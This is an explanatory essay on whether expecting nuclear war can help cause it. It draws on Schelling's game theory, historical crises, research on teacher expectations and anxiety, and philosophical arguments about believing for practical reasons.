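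A radar officer's belief can matter within minutes, but usually only by changing what someone else does. In Petrov's case, nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alarm, so Biggs's question has no yes-or-no answer, though it may have a probabilistic one. Suppose a government would launch after 2 per cent of the false alarms that an officer confirms and 0.1 per cent of those the officer doubts. Confirming a false alarm then adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of war. A second officer with independent data could remove most of that increase.

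An officer who can fire without further orders could also start a nuclear war by acting on a mistaken expectation. Pauly and McDermott point out that when a leader has delegated authority over nuclear weapons, someone else decides whether to use them. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the American fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because of standard alert procedures. If one of those pilots had misread what an approaching Soviet aircraft was doing, there might have been a nuclear explosion without any decision in Washington.

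An adviser matters most when the leader is close to changing a decision. Suppose a president would attack if the chance of being attacked seemed higher than 40 per cent. An adviser who raises the president's estimate by 10 points leads the country to war if the estimate was 35 per cent, but not if it was 10 per cent. In 1962, Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb Cuba, but he chose a blockade.

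A head of state with launch authority is like the depositor with $12 million. The American president, for example, can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. If such a leader launches a first strike out of mistaken fear, correcting that one person's belief could have prevented the war. But a leader who privately expects an attack and changes no orders has no more effect than the citizen with the tinned food.

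Leaders may not know in advance what they would do. In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance," a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that no government has a firm plan for every contingency. Its actions in a crisis depend on which interests people press and how its decision procedure works that day. A rival therefore has to allow for some chance of an attack that nobody has yet decided on.

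### Fear needs one side, peace needs two

In Schelling's payoff table, one leader's conviction that an attack is coming can be enough to cause a war. If North is sure that South will attack, North attacks, whatever South intended. If North is sure that South will hold back, North holds back, but there is peace only if South does too.

Suppose each leader independently has a 90 per cent chance of trusting the other enough to hold back. The chance of peace is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If North becomes perfectly trusting and South doesn't change, the chance of peace rises only to 90 per cent. If North instead becomes certain of attack, the chance of peace falls to zero. North's expectations alone can therefore bring about a war but can't guarantee peace. The same imbalance appeared in Schelling's game with known dangers, where both sides attacked if either was above the threshold.

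"Expect peace and it will come" is therefore bad advice to give one side. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that South will attack, whatever North believes. With Schelling's payoffs, holding back is worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.05

to North, while attacking is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A North that talked itself into trusting South would do worse, because its change of heart would not have altered South's plans. The advice makes more sense if both sides receive it and each knows that the other has accepted it.

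Trust by one side can still help if the other side can see it. Biggs cites an experiment by Bacharach, Guerra and Zizzo in which people who believed that others mistrusted them were less likely to behave in a trustworthy way. A government that cancels an alert may therefore encourage its rival to act in a trustworthy way, as well as avoid frightening it. However, an experiment with volunteers is weak evidence for how governments behave.

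One side can also stop a spiral of fear by refusing to react, as American officers did in November 1983. The same restraint would not have stopped a Soviet government that had already decided to strike.

### Differences between leaders

Because so much can depend on one person, it matters how that person handles fear. Pauly and McDermott start from Schelling's picture of two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to push the other off, because the rope would pull both of them down. But either can frighten the other by moving about on loose ground, where both might fall by accident. Schelling used this to explain how governments can put pressure on each other with weapons they would be mad to use.

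Pauly and McDermott object that accidents do not start nuclear wars by themselves. After a collision, a false alarm or even an accidental nuclear explosion, someone still has to choose whether to respond with nuclear weapons. Leaders differ in how much risk they tolerate, how well they control anger and fear, and how accurately they read an opponent, so two leaders with the same weapons and information may choose differently.

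This can restore the fear spiral that was missing from Schelling's first game. A leader may become more likely to attack by becoming more frightened, like the nervous householder. The rival also has to guess how the leader will react. Suppose a false alarm would convince any leader that the chance of attack was 50 per cent. Nine leaders in ten would wait until they were 80 per cent sure, but the tenth would attack at 40 per cent. A rival that learns of the alarm, but not which kind of leader it faces, must reckon with a 10 per cent chance of attack. Even a calm rival may strike first if its own threshold is lower than that.

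Two common errors may make matters worse. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may take risks they think they can reverse. Jervis argued that they also tend to see an opponent as more united than it is. In October 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. An American president could easily have taken this for Khrushchev's decision to escalate, but Kennedy did not retaliate.

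Leaders also have limited control over what a rival believes about them. In 1969 President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was angry enough to do anything, including use nuclear weapons. He had his adviser Henry Kissinger prepare to tell the Soviet ambassador that Nixon was out of control, and sent 18 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. A North Vietnamese official later explained that the bluff failed because American troops were leaving Vietnam, so Nixon's "big stick" was shrinking. The Soviet ambassador concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader. A president who wants to seem harmless may likewise find that a rival judges him by his troops rather than by how he acts.

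Pauly and McDermott use such cases to illustrate their theory, not to test it, and they mainly explain why nuclear threats work rather than why states pre-empt. They argue that strong emotions can also deter an attack, because the human desire for revenge makes retaliation believable even when it would achieve nothing.

### Evidence from the classroom

Psychologists have measured for decades how much one person's expectations change another's behaviour, mostly in schools. In the classic experiment, researchers choose a few children at random and tell their teacher that these children have unusual potential. At the end of the year, the researchers compare the chosen children with their classmates.

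Biggs reports that in a review of such experiments, the chosen children scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on intelligence tests under the most favourable conditions, when teachers received the false information at the start of the school year. At that size of effect, 63 per cent of them did better than the median child in the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there had been no effect. The real effect may be larger, because some teachers probably did not believe the researchers.

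Some groups responded much more strongly. In experiments with trainees in the Israeli army, the average effect was 0.86 standard deviations. Data from Michigan schools suggested an effect of 1.35 for Black students, whose predicted grade rose from a C to a B+ when a teacher's expectation rose from the lowest level to the highest. The Michigan teachers were no more likely to underestimate Black students than white students with the same past performance, but Black students suffered more when teachers underestimated them.

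Later studies confirm the effect but do not show it to be much larger. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) used North Carolina records of teachers' predictions and students' test scores. It compared the same students under different expectations and found that higher expectations raised scores in the fourth to eighth grades. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2020) used a survey in which two teachers had each predicted how far the same tenth-grade student would go in education, so the student's ability could not explain any difference between the predictions. A summary by IZA, a labour-economics institute in Germany, puts the effect at an elasticity of about 0.12, which means that a 10 per cent rise in a teacher's expectation would raise a student's chance of finishing college from 40 per cent to about 40.5 per cent.

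*Correlations and comparisons of teacher expectations achievement motivation academic achievement and creativity* (2025) describes an experiment that helps to explain how teachers' expectations affect students. Researchers told junior high school teachers, at random, that their students had either high or low potential. After a semester, a change in the students' own motivation accounted for 45 per cent of the effect on achievement.

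Teachers' predictions come true mostly because teachers judge their pupils accurately. *Investigating how the accuracy of teacher expectations of pupil performance relate to socioeconomic and genetic factors* (2022) found that in a group of English children, teachers' expectations accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in national test results at age 11 and 85 per cent at age 14. Those figures alone could reflect good judgement, self-fulfilment or both. But a difference of 0.32 standard deviations between two groups of equal size accounts for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in scores. The comparison is rough, because a false tip changes a teacher's opinion less than years of real differences between children do, but it suggests that accuracy explains most of the match between expectations and results.

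Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, reviewed 40 years of research and also concluded that expectations are mostly accurate and that their self-fulfilling effects are typically small but occasionally large. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reported that these effects are more likely to fade over time than to build up.

A teacher sees a student almost every day, sets the work and gives the marks. If the teacher's expectations usually have only a modest effect, there is little reason to think that a stranger's could influence a foreign leader who has never heard of that person. But the size of the classroom effect does not carry over to heads of state, because a test score changes by degrees, whereas a small change in belief may reverse the decision of a leader near the threshold for attacking. A teacher's expectation may also come true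 because it was accurate, and the same applies to anyone's prediction of an attack. Israeli leaders, for example, correctly predicted one on the morning of 6 October 1973.

### The anxious student

Merton's essay also includes a self-fulfilling prophecy that needs only one person. A student who is convinced they will fail spends more time worrying than studying, and then fails. The belief changes the student's own behavior, so it doesn't have to be communicated to anyone else.

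Theobald, Breitwieser and Brod (2022), in *Test Anxiety Does Not Predict Exam Performance When Knowledge Is Controlled For*, followed 309 German medical students preparing for their most important exam. An online platform recorded the students' answers to practice questions over 100 days. More anxious students did somewhat worse in the final exam, with a correlation of −0.20. But they had already done worse in mock exams during the last four weeks, and once Theobald and colleagues took those results into account, anxiety no longer predicted the final mark.

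The anxious students had learned less before the exam, as Merton's story implies, rather than forgetting what they knew when they entered the exam room. Students who started with more anxiety improved more slowly during the months of preparation. The study did not assign anxiety at random, so some may have been anxious because they were already finding it hard to learn.

Medical placebos are a clearer example of a belief affecting the person who holds it. Biggs cites a review of experiments in which researchers told people that an inactive treatment was an effective painkiller. The treatment reduced their pain by 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 in ordinary clinical trials, where patients know they might be getting a placebo.

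Someone who is sure that nuclear war is coming may sleep badly, abandon a degree or decide not to save for retirement. These effects can make that person's own future worse, as they feared, but they do not make a missile launch more likely.

### Does warning of nuclear war make it more likely?

The effect of a warning about war depends on how the people who hear it respond. People with influence over weapons may take precautions or prepare to attack, while people without that influence may do nothing. So even if expecting war can cause war, it doesn't follow that people should stop warning about it.

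Suppose a warning leads a government to raise its estimate of the chance of attack from 5 to 30 per cent. If its missiles are exposed and striking first becomes the better choice above 20 per cent, the warning is dangerous because it gives the government a reason to strike. If its missiles are on submarines and the threshold is 90 per cent, the government still does better to wait, and the warning is fairly harmless. Ten years earlier, the same warning might have persuaded a government with exposed missiles to buy submarines.

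The effect of a warning therefore depends on when it comes and what it predicts. A government warned years ahead can protect its weapons, improve its sensors or settle a dispute, but one warned minutes ahead can do little except launch or wait. A warning that a false alarm could start a war neither side wants gives both governments a reason to check their evidence, while a prediction that one side will attack on a particular day gives the other a reason to attack first.

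The false Soviet report about Israeli troops that helped cause the 1967 war was of the second kind. Reagan's discovery that Soviet leaders feared an American attack may have had the opposite effect, by making him more willing to reassure them. The 1957 Gaither report is harder to classify, because it gave the American government a good reason to protect its bombers but also urged it to launch them faster, which increased the risk of a mistake.

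A warning that war is possible gives a government reason to take precautions against it, but a warning that war is inevitable, if believed, leaves the government only to decide when to fight. Even so, fear does not always lead to useful preparation. Among the medical students, for example, the most worried made the least progress.

Biggs asks whether the outcome would change if the people involved understood how their own beliefs were shaping it. A warning about the fear spiral can provide that understanding by helping a government realise that its rival's alert is a response to its own. The warning will be less useful to two governments that already understand the spiral and still expect each other to attack.

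Governments also issue warnings that they don't believe, to gain support for weapons or to embarrass an opponent. Merton observed that people often come to believe their own propaganda. Miles argues that Soviet leaders exaggerated the danger of an American attack in the early 1980s. If he is right, Soviet officers who took the speeches seriously may have been a greater danger to those leaders than the American response was.

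Counting warnings and wars would not easily show whether warnings cause wars or prevent them. People warn more when the danger is greater, so warnings would tend to come before wars even if they never caused any. And a warning that prevented a war would look the same in the count as one that was never needed.

### Is "it would come true" a reason to believe it?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford argued that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence, however comforting or useful the belief may be. Even if expecting peace helped to bring it about, he would not have accepted that as a reason to expect it.

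The philosopher William James argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some facts cannot come about unless people first believe they will. In one of his examples, a few robbers loot a train full of passengers. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger fears being shot before anyone else resists. If every passenger believed that the rest would resist too, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains.

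James's example supports shared faith better than private faith. If one passenger becomes convinced that the others will help and stands up while they stay seated, that passenger gets shot. North is in the same position if it trusts South but South does not trust it.

More recent philosophers have looked at cases involving only one person. David Velleman argued in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) that people can be entitled to believe any of several things about what they will do, because whichever they believe will come true. A person who thinks "I'll walk home" and therefore walks home has not ignored any evidence. His argument may apply to North's belief that North will hold back, but not to its belief that South will, because South makes that decision.

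Hilary Greaves described a stranger case in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and his chance of success always equals his confidence. If he is 30 per cent confident, his chance is 30 per cent, so any level of confidence is correct. On a common measure of accuracy, the expected error of a confidence *x* is *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at both 0 and 1. Bob would therefore be perfectly accurate if he were certain of success or certain of falling. Accuracy gives him no reason to prefer one to the other, even though he would survive only in the first case.

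North's expectations may also be self-fulfilling if South can observe North's conduct and respond to it. If North estimates the chance that South will attack as *x*, that estimate is self-fulfilling if North's acting on it makes the actual chance *x*.

| South's chance of attack when North's estimate is *x* | Beliefs that confirm themselves |
|---|---|
| 5%, whatever North believes | 5% |
| 5% plus half of *x* | 10% |
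| 0 if *x* is below 50%, and 100% if it is above | 0 and 100% |
| Exactly *x* | Any |

In the first two rows, only one belief is correct. If South's chance of attack is 5 per cent plus half of *x*, a North that decides to believe there is no chance of attack will reduce the danger from 10 to 5 per cent, but its belief will be false. The third row corresponds to Schelling's game without irrational attacks, assuming South can foresee what North will do. In this case, North gets whichever outcome it expects, peace or attack. Since either belief would prove correct, North can't choose between them by asking which would come true.

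North has a good reason to *want* the peaceful belief, since peace is worth 1 and joint attack is worth 0. Philosophers usually distinguish this kind of practical reason from evidence that a belief is true. A large bribe would give someone a practical reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese, but no evidence that it is. Followers of James think that practical reasons can sometimes justify a belief when the evidence leaves the matter open, while followers of Clifford think that such reasons can justify only actions, including actions that would change the evidence.

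North may also be unable to adopt the belief at all. Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* (1973) that people cannot simply choose what to believe, because to believe something is to take it to be true. Merton, too, wrote that questioning a deep-rooted belief is "no simple act of the will". A president who has just read a frightening intelligence report cannot decide to find it unconvincing the way a president can decide to cancel an alert.

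North can fear an attack and still have reason not to strike first, as long as it puts the chance of that attack below its threshold. If North's weapons are safe enough to give it a threshold of 90 per cent, it does better by holding back even if it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that South will attack.
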